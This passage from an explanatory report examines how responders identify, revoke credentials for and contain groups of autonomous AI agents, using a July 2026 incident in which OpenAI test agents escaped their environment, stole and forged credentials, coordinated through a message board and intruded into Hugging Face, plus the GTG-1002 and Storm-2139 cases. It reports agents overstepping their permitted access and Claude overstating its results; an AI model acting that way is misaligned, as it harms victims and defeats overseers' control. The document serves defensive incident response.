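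Identifying agents can weaken the anonymity of their users, who might be looking for a women's shelter, contacting a journalist or reading about an illness. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that weaker anonymity can endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and suppress unusual ideas. Even a random identifier can reveal a lot if websites record it everywhere the agent goes, as they do with cookies.

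One way to keep the name from the website is to have a trusted intermediary hold it and release it only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. But the identity provider would still see every service the agent uses, as South and colleagues point out, and a government could force it to hand over the records. Giving the agent a different identifier for each service would stop websites from combining their records on it, but ten companies attacked by the same agent would then appear to have ten different attackers until the provider connected them.

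The anonymity objection is persuasive against requiring agents to identify themselves for everything they do, particularly reading public pages. It is weaker for large bank transfers, where people already have to identify themselves and the main change would be to apply the same rule to their agents.

**Stolen identities.** Even if every agent carried an identifier, every service demanded one and every issuer was honest, the identifier on a harmful request might not belong to the party responsible. Someone who steals instance 7's key can act as instance 7, and the log will attribute those actions to the bicycle shop. Chan and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to show that the system was wrong, and they advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive.

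The July agents show how an identifier can fail even when the operator isn't trying to hide anything. OpenAI could have signed everything its agents sent through its normal internet connection. But the agents were not supposed to have such a connection, and once they had taken over an outside machine, requests from that machine would not have carried OpenAI's signature. Even a perfect login record at Hugging Face would have listed the people whose leaked credentials the agents had used.

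## Shared, leaked and forged credentials

All forty of the bicycle shop's instances open their spreadsheet with the same key. A log that shows the key in use on forty machines links their actions, but the key doesn't identify which instance did what. The owner can cut off all forty instances from the spreadsheet by canceling the key.

How much the link proves depends on who else holds the key. Before the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI gave its agents a credential for the package store that, it reports, many of its research workloads shared by design. Anyone who saw it in the store's log would have learned little more than that the request came from OpenAI's research environment. A leaked key proves even less, because strangers may be using it. Sharing a key also makes it more disruptive to cut the group off. If the shop's bookkeeping agent opens the spreadsheet with the same key as the price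 checkers, revoking the key stops the bookkeeping agent too.

### How revocation works

*Revocation* means making a credential stop working before it expires. How soon it takes effect depends on who checks the credential and how often.

A service normally checks a password only at login. If the owner changes the password, the next login with the old one fails, but a program that logged in earlier may still have an open session.

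After login, the service usually gives the program a token so that it doesn't have to send the password with every request. Most tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever holds them, like a cinema ticket. Some are random strings that contain no information, so the service has to check with the issuer that the token is still valid. The issuer can therefore end access by changing one record.

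If a service has to ask the issuer about every request, each check takes time and fails whenever the issuer is offline. A *signed token* lets the service check a credential without contacting the issuer. The issuer writes the holder's name, permissions and expiry time into the token and signs it with a secret signing key. Any service can then check the signature with the matching public key. But a service that doesn't contact the issuer won't know if the issuer has revoked a token.

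Issuers therefore keep signed access tokens short-lived and often hand out a *refresh token* with them. When an access token expires, the program sends the refresh token to the issuer and gets a new access token, so nobody has to log in again every hour. The issuer can refuse the next exchange, but the last access token it issued keeps working until it expires.

A stolen signing key is much worse than a stolen token because the thief can forge tokens with any name, permissions and expiry date. The issuer has no record of the forged tokens, so it can't look them up and cancel them.

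| Credential | How long access survives revocation | What needs replacing |
|---|---|---|
| Password | New logins fail at once, but open sessions continue until they expire or the service ends them | The password in every program that uses it, and any tokens obtained with it |
| Bearer token checked with the issuer | Until the next request, or a few minutes longer if the service remembers earlier answers | That token |
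| Signed token checked locally | Until it expires | That token, or the signing key if the expiry time is too far off |
| Refresh token | Until the last access token obtained with it stops working | The refresh token and its access tokens |
| Signing key | Until every service stops trusting the matching public key | The key pair and every legitimate token signed with it |

### A token revoked after ten minutes

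Suppose an issuer creates a signed token at 12:00 that is valid for 60 minutes. An agent steals it, and a responder revokes it at 12:10. If services check it only locally, it still works until 13:00, so the agent has

60 − 10 = 50 minutes

of access left. At one action every 22 seconds, the average for the actions Hugging Face recovered, that is enough time for about 136 more actions. The July agents needed much less time to spread what they had stolen. According to OpenAI's timeline, live Hugging Face production credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after one of Hugging Face's machines first disclosed its internal settings.

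Shorter lifetimes help, since a ten-minute token works for at most ten minutes after it is revoked. A stolen refresh token makes things worse because the agent can use it to get new access tokens. If the agent gets a one-hour access token at 12:09 and the responder revokes both tokens at 12:10, the access token still works for another 59 minutes.

The responder can end access sooner by replacing the signing key. Suppose the issuer replaces the key and withdraws the old public key at 12:15, and every service downloads the current list of public keys every five minutes. The stolen token stops working by 12:20 instead of 13:00. But if 2,000 employees are using tokens signed with the old key, they lose access too. Those whose programs have a working refresh token may regain access within seconds, while the rest have to log in again.

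Routine key changes avoid the disruption by keeping the old public key on the list until the old tokens expire. In an emergency, that overlap would let the stolen token keep working. If the agents have stolen the signing key itself, the overlap would also give them more time to forge new tokens.

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. It covers weaknesses in how systems protect, validate and revoke tokens, according to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*. In *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, Łaskawiec (2026) reads the draft as suggesting that systems replace signing keys automatically and provide a way to revoke specific tokens. He compared the draft with Keycloak, an open-source login server, and found a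 very similar request for automatic key replacement already in the project's backlog.

### Telling other services about a revocation

An issuer can also end a signed token early by telling other services about the revocation. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body for online identity, announced final standards for doing this. The Shared Signals Framework sets out how one system sends security events to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about changes to a session, such as its revocation. *OpenID CAEP 1.0* says services can use the events to reduce access for "shared human or robotic users", so agents' accounts are within its scope.

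Suppose the bicycle shop's owner tells her identity provider that someone has stolen an agent's token for the wholesaler's catalogue. The provider sends the wholesaler a signed event to report that it has revoked the session. The wholesaler checks the signature, finds the session and refuses the next request, even if the token has 50 minutes left.

The standards leave room for different implementations, so *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) defines a common minimum. Every event must carry a signature, which stops a stranger from locking people out with fake revocations. The sender can push events to the receiver, or the receiver can poll for them. In the example, a push at 12:10 could end access within seconds, while a wholesaler that polls every five minutes might accept the token until 12:15.

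The best-known implementation is Microsoft's continuous access evaluation, generally available since January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). It began with email, Teams and SharePoint, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. Wong (2025) announced support in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams, where employees could previously keep access for up to an hour after an administrator disabled their accounts. Agents often use accounts that belong to programs rather than people, which Microsoft calls service principals. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses instant revocation for these accounts but notes that only some Microsoft 365 services use continuous evaluation.

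Faster revocation has also led to longer token lifetimes. When Microsoft introduced the feature, it planned to raise lifetimes to 24 hours in sessions that use it, since revocation would no longer depend on expiry. Tokens then need fewer refreshes, which makes services more reliable. But if the revocation event never arrived, a token revoked after ten minutes could work for another 23 hours and 50 minutes.

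Events also reach only services that have agreed to receive them, and they are a poor defence against forged tokens. A service can block the name on a forged token, but anyone with the signing key can forge another in a different name. Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, argues that once an attacker has a token, the speed of revocation determines the outcome of the incident. That is plausible for a single stolen token, but in July the agents also collected credentials that gave them new ways to get in.

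### The credentials in the July case

The agents received some credentials from OpenAI, found others in public, stole many more, and finally made their own.

| Date | Credential | How the agents got it | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From May | Shared package-store credential | OpenAI supplied it | Install packages and leave messages for one another |
| June 26 | Administrator token for the store | A flaw in how the store refreshed tokens | Create two administrator accounts within 22 minutes |
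| July 9 | Anonymous store tokens valid for a year | The store issued them | Limited access; later attempts to become administrator failed |
| July 9 | Another person's account on Organization 1's platform | A public archive of leaked text | Store tools and data outside OpenAI |
| July 10 | 14 Hugging Face user tokens | A public dataset | Write to the platform |
| July 11 | Hugging Face production credentials | Flaws in how it processed datasets | Reach its cloud services and internal systems |
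| July 12 | A forged Hugging Face token | Hugging Face's signing material | Download a 731-megabyte private file |
| July 13 | The package store's signing key | A flaw that let them run code in the store | Forge administrator tokens |
| July 19 | The same signing key | Copies left in the store | Regain administrator access |

The message board made each discovery more damaging. Once one agent had posted the 14 user tokens there, an agent that joined the next day could use them without having to find them.

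The agents broke into Hugging Face through software flaws, but nearly every later step relied on valid credentials or permissions that the systems had already granted, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026). One stored object held 136 keys. The secrets the agents reached included a credential that Hugging Face shared across several *clusters*, groups of machines that it managed together. Hugging Face says the agent gained full administrator rights on two clusters within one second. (OpenAI describes administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a privileged program in another.) Sharing credentials therefore also made Hugging Face easier to attack.

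### Does revoking the shared credential stop the group?

Revoking a credential that every agent in a group uses will stop them all if they need it, can't get it reissued or forge a replacement, and haven't already used it to gain other access. The July agents' package-store credential met none of these conditions, but the bicycle shop's model key probably meets them all. If it is the shop's only key and the owner doesn't give the instances a new one, they can't run without it.

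On July 5, OpenAI took the compromised package store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential from new workloads and resumed cyber tests on July 7. By the next afternoon, new agents had a message board in the rebuilt store. Willison reports that they used a part of the store that required no login. METR says the board needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and that the store wasn't designed to stop users from communicating. On either account, agents could coordinate without the old credential as long as they could still use the store.

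Revocation still helped, because once the shared credential was gone and the refresh flaw was blocked, the agents' next attempts to become administrators failed. They had lost administrator access on July 5 and did not regain it until July 13, when they exploited a different flaw. Between those dates they obtained year-long tokens that would have worked until July 2027 unless someone revoked them. These were still much less dangerous than an administrator token that lasted an hour, because the risk from a token depends on its permissions as well as its lifetime.

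**The agents could replace cancelled tokens.** In June, an agent could use the shared credential and the refresh flaw to obtain an administrator token. If responders had cancelled only that token, the agents could have obtained another in the same way. At Hugging Face, the agents used a compromised machine's identity to request new tokens, so cancelling those tokens would have achieved little while the agents controlled the machine. noze points out that once the agents had Hugging Face's signing key, they no longer needed to steal tokens.

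A stolen signing key can remain useful for days. On July 19, agents regained administrator access at OpenAI using the package-store key that others had stolen six days earlier. An encrypted copy was still in the store, along with the means to decrypt it. The key let the new agents make credentials whenever they wanted, so they didn't need any program or account from the earlier intrusion to still be working.

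OpenAI had not replaced the key because it had not yet discovered the theft. Automatic key replacement, unlike faster revocation, helps even when nobody knows about a theft. If OpenAI had changed the key every day and immediately stopped accepting the old one, the copy from July 13 would have been useless by July 19, and the new agents would have needed to steal the current key.

**The credentials had already led to other access.** In June, the agents used the administrator token to create their own accounts. Revoking the token would not have removed those accounts or the programs that the agents later installed in the store. The agents also had 14 Hugging Face user tokens, and by the evening of July 11 they had gone on to collect credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, code repositories, messaging platform and private network. Revoking the user tokens then would have blocked 14 accounts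 but left all of that other access in place.

Stolen credentials don't always lead to immediate damage. The agents took the key to Hugging Face's private network at 20:18 UTC on July 11 but didn't use it until almost 27 hours later. If Hugging Face had replaced the key in that time, it could have kept them out, at least until they stole the replacement. So revoking a credential can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop the group, because it can block one of its next moves.

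### An order of work for responders

These failures suggest an order for the work, assuming responders have time to prepare. If agents are destroying data or still collecting secrets, responders may have to disconnect the affected machines immediately, even if that warns the agents and loses some evidence.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Responders should copy logs, files and disks before they delete anything, because these may be the only record of what the agents stole. On July 5, OpenAI kept the compromised store's storage when it took the store offline. Later in the month, Hugging Face credentials in files that OpenAI had preserved from the agents' staging account helped connect the two companies' investigations. The copies contain working secrets, so they need to be somewhere the agents can't reach.

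2. **Find the derived credentials.** For each stolen credential, responders should list the accounts and tokens it could create and the secrets it could read, then repeat the search for each of those. Otherwise, they may cancel the credential that started the intrusion and miss the ones that the agents now use. Because logs are often incomplete, it is safer to treat everything within reach as stolen. Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew the agents had affected, then began replacing others as a precaution.

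3. **Replace the signing keys.** As long as services trust a stolen key, the agents can forge a new token for every one that responders cancel. Responders should create the new key on a machine the agents haven't reached and store it somewhere they can't read. On July 19, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets-management service, including master keys for the package store. A new key in the same place could have been stolen as easily as the old one.

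4. **Revoke everything together.** If responders spent ten minutes on each of the 136 keys in Hugging Face's stored object, one after another, they would need 22 hours and 40 minutes. During that time, the agents could use the remaining keys to steal the replacements, and each failed login would warn them to hurry. Responders should therefore prepare all the replacements, switch to them at the same time, and end open sessions as well as cancelling passwords and tokens. Legitimate programs need their new credentials at that moment too, or the response will cause an outage of its own.

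5. **Watch for reuse.** Responders should keep logging attempts to use the old credentials. A failed attempt can reveal a machine or instance that still has a copy, and a successful one reveals a service that the responders missed. They should also search shared storage for leftover keys and forging code, so that the next group of agents doesn't find them as it did on July 19. The monitoring system needs fresh credentials as well, because the 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

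## What cloud and model providers can do together

Even if the rival's technician changes every key she owns, the bicycle shop's agents will still have their machines, their spreadsheet and their model. Each of these is hosted by a company where she has no account or authority, so she can't stop the group unless those companies act.

### What each provider can see and stop

Cloud hosts, code and data hosts, identity providers, domain registrars and network operators may be able to help, as well as the model provider. A *domain registrar* sells names such as example.org, and a *registry* manages all names with an ending such as .org. A *network operator* carries traffic between other people's machines. The delays below are rough estimates that assume the company is willing to act.

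| Provider | What it sees | What it can stop | Likely delay | Who else may suffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text in and out, the account, where calls come from | Model calls | Minutes for a known account, days to find related ones | The owner of a stolen key, other programs on the account |
| Cloud host | Machines, traffic, the customer renting them | Machines and their outgoing traffic | Minutes to hours | A customer whose machine the intruder took over |
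| Code or data host | Logins, uploads, downloads | Files and staging accounts | Minutes to hours | People who rely on honest files in the same account |
| Identity provider | Logins and token exchanges | Sessions and new tokens | Seconds to an hour or more, depending on the tokens | Everyone who shares the login |
| Registrar or registry | Who registered a name, where it points | The name and everything under it | Hours by agreement, weeks or months through a court | Every innocent site under that name |
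| Network operator | Addresses and traffic volumes, rarely contents | Traffic to or from an address | Minutes | Everyone behind a shared address |

A model provider can usually stop a hosted group most cleanly, because the agents can't choose their next step without calling the model. But a script they have left on a victim's machine can run without the model, so someone who controls that machine has to remove it.

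Two providers can sometimes work out together what neither would notice alone. The forty machines that fetched the pedal page also called the model. If the technician sends the model providers the forty addresses and the times, each provider can search for an account that called from all the addresses. Many customers may share one address, but hardly any account except the shop's would have used all forty. The shop couldn't hide by renting the machines from ten hosts, because the calls would still be made through one account. Unlike a canary search, this search needs no planted text and works for requests that have already happened.

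The method fails when the agents send their traffic through someone else's machine. In July, the agents' outside base used an address that belonged to a Modal customer, while the models ran inside OpenAI's network.

Investigators also have to ask the right company. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and for those customers Microsoft, not OpenAI, keeps the logs. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing discussed below, describes the rules at the time. Azure stored prompts and answers in the customer's own region for up to 30 days, so an investigator who asked later than that would probably have found the text gone. Employees could read the stored text only after an automated system had flagged it, and some approved customers could switch the storage off altogether.

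### GTG-1002: a model provider acts first

A model provider can detect an espionage campaign from its own records, as Anthropic did in September 2025 with a group it calls GTG-1002. The group's members told Anthropic's model, Claude, that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, so single requests revealed little. Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained.

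During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets. Its report doesn't give the number of banned accounts or name any victims.

The first ban would have warned the group, but waiting ten days to ban all the accounts together would have let the agents keep stealing data. Acting immediately seems better when intrusions are under way.

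The bans also couldn't undo what the agents had already done. In one intrusion, Claude created a backdoor account in the victim's systems. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, who may not have needed Claude. Only the victims could remove that access, so the notifications mattered as much as the bans.

Victims also had to check what Anthropic told them. Claude often overstated its results, and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. A model provider that reads such a claim in its logs may tell a company that its passwords were stolen when they weren't. The provider sees only what passed through its model, but the company can check the claim against its own login records.

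Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for others to use. They wanted *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that defenders can search for in their own logs. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, who said Anthropic's report had none and offered no actionable intelligence. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who made the same objection.

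Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public.

There can be good reasons for that, since intruders can use a published list to see which servers to abandon. But by the time the report came out in November, Anthropic had banned the accounts and the group must have known, so there was less reason for secrecy. A hospital or a small manufacturer outside the sharing agreements had no way to check whether it was among the victims that Anthropic had missed. However, the group mostly used ordinary open-source tools, for which, as Beaumont himself noted, defenders already had detections, so fingerprints of those tools would have added little. The addresses of the group's own servers would probably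 have been more useful.

The claim that China was behind the campaign also depends partly on private evidence. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, targets that fitted the interests of China's security ministry, and operators who kept office hours and took weekends off. He said he could not disclose everything, so outsiders have to take much of the attribution on trust.

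### Storm-2139: stolen keys and a court order

A model provider can ban an account on its own, but it usually needs a registrar's help or a court order to take a website away from its owner. Microsoft took both kinds of action against a group it calls Storm-2139, which resold access to AI models using other people's keys. The users were people generating images, including sexual images of celebrities, but a group of AI agents could get access to models in the same way.

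According to Microsoft's complaint, one part of the group built the tools, another ran the service, and customers used it. A customer's program sent each request to a relay server, which attached a stolen Azure key and passed the request through a Cloudflare connection to Microsoft. The finished picture went to a machine at an Amazon address before it reached the customer.

Each company on that route could have seen its own part of the activity as normal. Microsoft saw a valid key that belonged to a real business, Cloudflare carried traffic for one of its users, and Amazon supplied an ordinary rented machine. The businesses that owned the keys might have noticed an unusual bill. Microsoft noticed first, in late July 2024, because the group was using the keys to generate prohibited pictures. If the group had made harmless-looking requests instead, the theft might have gone on much longer.

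Microsoft could cut off the stolen keys by itself, and Dark Reading's *Microsoft Cracks Down on Malicious Copilot AI Use* reports that it revoked the group's access. For other measures, it went to a federal court in Virginia. Most of the people it later identified lived abroad, but Microsoft argued that the court had jurisdiction because the group had used a .org and a .net address, whose registries are in Reston, Virginia.

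Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the case to December 19, nearly five months after Microsoft discovered the abuse. By January 10 it was public that a judge had let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme. In February, seven months after the discovery, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says the first filing helped the company learn more about the group. Once the court papers became public, members began blaming one another, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyer to implicate rivals. One message claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users, though its author had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online. By its own assessment, Microsoft has effectively disrupted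 the group, but it adds that no disruption is complete in one day.

Five months is far too long when agents can replace a website in minutes. The lawsuit was more useful for identifying those responsible than for stopping the abuse quickly. But a court can make later takedowns faster. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes cases in which a court-appointed monitor let the company take down new infrastructure as it appeared. In a case against a Chinese espionage group, the monitor served from December 2021 until June 2025.

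A court order can also protect evidence. In its 2026 case over two families of malicious software, Amadey and StealC, Microsoft asked the court to order registries and registrars to transfer or disable the domains, block later changes to them and preserve their contents. A registrar that deletes a suspicious domain at a victim's request may destroy the records that would have led to its owner.

### The bystanders of July 2026

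A Modal customer's application became the agents' base in July, and Organization 1 hosted their staging account. Neither Modal nor Organization 1 had attacked anyone. Could either have noticed the agents without help?

Modal had the better chance of seeing unusual traffic. The agents took full control of the customer's container, the walled-off space in which its application ran. Modal says they did not break out of it into the platform. OpenAI says they used the container to call other companies' services with leaked credentials, forward requests through short-lived tunnels, and post results on public websites. They also enrolled it in Hugging Face's private network. A small application that suddenly does all this looks suspicious.

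However, the application belonged to a security benchmark, where running attack code is normal. Modal would also have had to inspect a customer's traffic closely, which most customers would not want from a cloud host. The customer knew what the application was for, so it could more easily have noticed that strangers were using it. Modal might have helped most by sending an automatic warning earlier that anyone on the internet could run code there without logging in.

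Organization 1 could have looked at how people were using the account. A routine search for leaked credentials might have found the account owner's before the agents did. Hosts can also scan public files for credentials like those the agents stored there, although a scan won't find them if they are encrypted. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of that one account.

Organization 1's download records may have held a more valuable clue. The agents tricked OpenAI's package store into fetching files from the account. If the host logged those downloads, it probably recorded an OpenAI network address. The address alone would have meant little, since a company like OpenAI presumably downloads public files routinely. But Hugging Face had found the same account during its investigation, and the address could have helped it work out which company to contact.

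The agents also misused Hugging Face's hosting service. One of the public datasets they used as dead drops held commands for the company's compromised machines, and a script on each machine checked for new ones every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, so if the script had run on all of them for a full day, the dataset would have received about 708,000 requests. A provider can recognize steady, identical requests from a company's own machines to a newly made public dataset as a warning sign without any knowledge of AI.

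Smaller services had almost no evidence to work with. One group of requests passed through a website-testing service and a company that takes screenshots of web pages. The screenshot company would have seen only a request to capture a rather strange page.

To catch the agents earlier, Modal, Organization 1 or Hugging Face would have had to decide that unusual activity on its own systems justified contacting someone it didn't know.

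### How long victims waited to hear

The company whose agents did the damage may know about it before anyone else does. How quickly it tells the others has varied enormously.

| Case | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the package store's software | July 5, 2026: OpenAI's responders find the compromise | July 6: OpenAI tells JFrog, which makes the software | 1 |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | July 11–13: agents compromise its production systems | July 20: OpenAI tells Hugging Face | 7 to 9 |
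| Australian Medicare portal | June 18: an OpenAI agent reaches the portal | September 10: the Australian government learns of it | 84 |
| Breaches disclosed by Anthropic | April: the earliest breaches | July 30: Anthropic discloses them publicly | 91 to 120 |

These figures measure different intervals. The JFrog figure starts when OpenAI's staff found the problem, and the others start when the agents acted. Anthropic's figure ends with a public announcement, so the affected organisations may have heard sooner. The two longest delays also don't show how much time was spent noticing the problem and how much deciding whom to tell. In the Hugging Face case, nearly all of the delay was spent noticing the problem, since OpenAI passed on the news the day it made the connection.

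Better monitoring would shorten the time it takes to notice what agents have done, and a deadline for telling victims would shorten the rest of the delay. But if the deadline starts on discovery, it gives an operator that doesn't know what its agents have done no reason to look harder.

If a victim is notified late, the evidence it needs may already be gone. Under a 30-day rule like Azure's, a provider would have deleted the text of a June 18 session by July 18, 54 days before the Australian government heard about the portal. An operator may keep its own test records for longer, but the victim's logs and those of any relay may also have expired.

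Companies have a reason to wait, because an early notice may name the wrong victim or miss much of the damage, and lawyers will want to check it. But the first message can be short. An operator can give the time, the system and the address its agent used, ask the victim to keep its logs, and send the analysis later.

Data breach laws don't fill this gap well. They generally require the organisation that held the data to give notice, for the benefit of the people the data describes. That organisation can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and the company whose agent got in may have no similar duty to tell it.

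### What the law lets providers share

If a model provider finds the bicycle shop's account, it may be allowed to tell the rival or the police, depending on what it would reveal and which country's law applies.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share *cyber threat indicators*, such as malicious addresses and descriptions of how an attack works, with one another and with the government. The act protects companies from lawsuits and competition law over this sharing, provided that they first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. A list of forty malicious addresses would qualify as threat indicators, but most of a customer's full conversation with a model would not.

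The act has become an unreliable basis for planning. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, Congress revived it that November, and a later extension ran only to September 30, 2026. Unless Congress renews it again, companies that share information after that date won't have its protections. Sharing isn't illegal without the act, but cautious lawyers have more reason to advise against it.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers customer records, though courts have not settled how far it applies to model providers. Where it applies, a provider may generally give account details, but not the contents of messages, to a private company. It needs a specific exception or a legal order before it gives the same details to the police. The rival's technician might therefore get the shop's name more easily than a detective could, unless the provider's own privacy terms forbid sharing it.

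**Emergencies.** The same act lets a provider hand over contents and records without an order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. An agent inside a hospital's systems might meet that test, but an overloaded website or a stolen set of benchmark solutions would not, however fast the agents were acting.

American police generally need a warrant to read the contents of an account, but a subpoena is enough for basic details such as a name and a means of payment. While they prepare the paperwork, police can ask a provider to preserve what it has for 90 days, and can renew the request. When logs expire after 30 days, this request may be the most urgent step in the case.

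**Other countries.** Police traditionally obtain evidence from abroad through a request from one government to another, which often takes months. America's CLOUD Act of 2018 allows agreements that let foreign police send orders directly to American companies in serious cases. Britain and Australia have such agreements.

The EU's e-evidence regulation has applied since August 18, 2026. An authority in one member country can now order a provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Companies outside the EU that offer services there have to name someone who can receive the orders. Orders for more strictly protected data need a judge's approval. The orders can be used only in criminal investigations, so a victim can't send one.

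In July the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. An eight-hour order could have been just fast enough if somebody had known at the start whom to send it to, but a ten-day order would have been far too slow. Court orders are therefore mostly useful for establishing who was responsible, and stopping the agents depends on what companies may do voluntarily.

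### Identity checks on cloud customers

Governments could also require cloud hosts to identify their customers, as banks do, before an incident happens. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American hosts verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train very large AI models. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025, but a 2021 order still supported the identity checks. The rule was still a proposal at the end of 2025.

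Identity checks would have done little in the cases described here, though they would make it harder for an intruder to rent machines under a false name. The Modal customer and the owner of the account at Organization 1 were both real customers. Storm-2139 used keys that belonged to legitimate businesses, and OpenAI would have passed any identity check.

People also get around the checks. Internet Cases' *Computer Crime* describes a complaint in which Microsoft accuses two people of opening more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to obtain certificates from a service meant to vouch for software makers. The certificates allegedly made malicious software look trustworthy.

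Checks on customers who only rent a machine would probably be weaker, because there are many of them and most spend little. The checks are still likely to be worthwhile for large purchases. A host that learns that 400 new accounts share one payment card has found a group before it does any harm. For a bicycle shop that spends $10 a month, a working contact address that the host tests occasionally might be more useful than a copy of the owner's passport, because the usual problem with a careless operator is reaching her outside business hours.

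### When to suspend, and the risk of being wrong

Providers that wait for certainty will usually be too late, so they need a way to act on incomplete evidence. A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let *p* be the probability that an account is causing harm, *H* the harm per hour that a suspension would prevent, and *C* the cost per hour to a customer who turns out to be innocent. On average, suspending does more good than harm when

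p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H).

Suppose the agents are causing $2,000 of damage an hour. If suspending an account would cost an innocent parts shop $500 an hour, the provider should act once it is more than 20% sure the account is involved. If the account runs a hospital's appointment system and suspending it would cost $50,000 an hour, the provider should be more than 96% sure.

A provider needs less evidence to justify milder measures. If it can pause one key at a cost of $100 an hour, the threshold in the same example falls to about 5%. A provider that can slow down a single instance, or block its outgoing traffic while leaving everything else running, can justify acting much earlier than one that can only close the account. The per-instance credentials described earlier help here too.

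In practice, a provider bears little of the harm from either a wrongful suspension or a late one, so it may suspend too readily when a public scandal threatens and too slowly when the customer is large. The formula also assumes the account holder is either guilty or uninvolved. If an attacker is using a stolen key, the provider can be right about the activity and still shut down an honest business.

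A warning gives the customer a chance to explain. According to Microsoft's complaint, Azure's policy was to email customers about confirmed abuse and usually let them respond or fix it, except in severe or repeated cases. That works well for the bicycle shop. A hostile operator would use the warning to move its agents elsewhere, which is why courts sometimes act in secret. In 2023 a judge ordered three internet companies to block websites belonging to Storm-1152, a seller of fake Microsoft accounts. The order became public only the following week, according to American Banker's *Court orders shutdown of websites said to target Microsoft, aid hackers*.

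Acting in secret also excludes the party most likely to spot a mistake. In 2014 a judge let Microsoft take over domains belonging to No-IP, a company that gave its users free web addresses, without hearing from No-IP first. Criminals had used some of the addresses. Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* (2014) quotes No-IP's complaint that the seizure affected millions of innocent users. That figure is No-IP's own, but Microsoft acknowledged that a technical error had cut off some innocent customers. No-IP says it had its own abuse team, so a phone call might have been enough to get the criminals' addresses removed without affecting the others, though Microsoft had told the court that No-IP was part of the problem.

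Cooperation can make such mistakes worse. If a cloud host, a model provider and a registrar all act automatically on one another's reports, the bicycle shop could lose its machines, its access to the model and its website in one night because of a single false match. It would then look as if three companies had each found evidence against the shop, when two had only relied on the first one's report. Each provider should therefore check a report against its own records before taking drastic action, and the report should say where the evidence came from.

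Competition law also favors sharing evidence but deciding separately whether to refuse service. American regulators said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to break the law. An agreement between rivals to refuse service to a particular customer is much riskier, especially if that customer is building a competing model. Deciding separately avoids most of that risk but loses some time, because the slowest provider may take days to reach the decision that the first reached in minutes.

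## Stopping a group that keeps changing

Even if every provider agrees to help the rival's technician, she still has to decide what to ask for and how to tell whether it worked. If the server log goes quiet, the bicycle shop's agents may have stopped for good, or they may be renting forty new machines.

*Containment* means ending a group's ability to do further harm, including its ability to rebuild. A responder can therefore judge a measure by what the group can no longer do, even after replacing its instances, channels, credentials, machines or models.

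### What each measure takes away

A *foothold* is any account, process, token or machine through which an intruder can return. Removing a foothold is one of the most common containment measures and usually the easiest to undo.

| Measure | Bicycle shop example | Still works if the group replaces | Fails if the group has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an action | The rival puts its prices behind a login | Instances and machines | Another target, or a login |
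| Removing a foothold | A host deletes one rented machine | Nothing similar to what it lost | Any way to get another |
| Cutting a channel | The owner closes the spreadsheet | Instances | Another place to leave messages |
| Isolating a network | A host blocks all traffic to and from the machines | Instances and credentials inside the network | A route through a permitted service, or a base outside |
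| Stopping the computation | The model provider refuses the shop's calls | Channels, credentials and machines | Another source of model output |

Stopping the computation is the most thorough of these measures, but it doesn't remove accounts and scripts the agents have left elsewhere. Isolation can limit those scripts, but only on machines the responder controls.

### Removing footholds faster than they appear

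Suppose a group has *N* footholds, each one produces *b* new ones an hour on average, and responders remove *c* an hour. The group shrinks only when

c > b × N.

With 40 footholds and b = 0.1, the group initially gains four an hour, so it keeps growing even if responders remove three an hour. The new footholds multiply too, and the total reaches about 57 after ten hours.

| Removed per hour | Result, starting from 40 footholds |
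|---|---|
| 3 | About 140 after a day |
| 4 | Still 40 |
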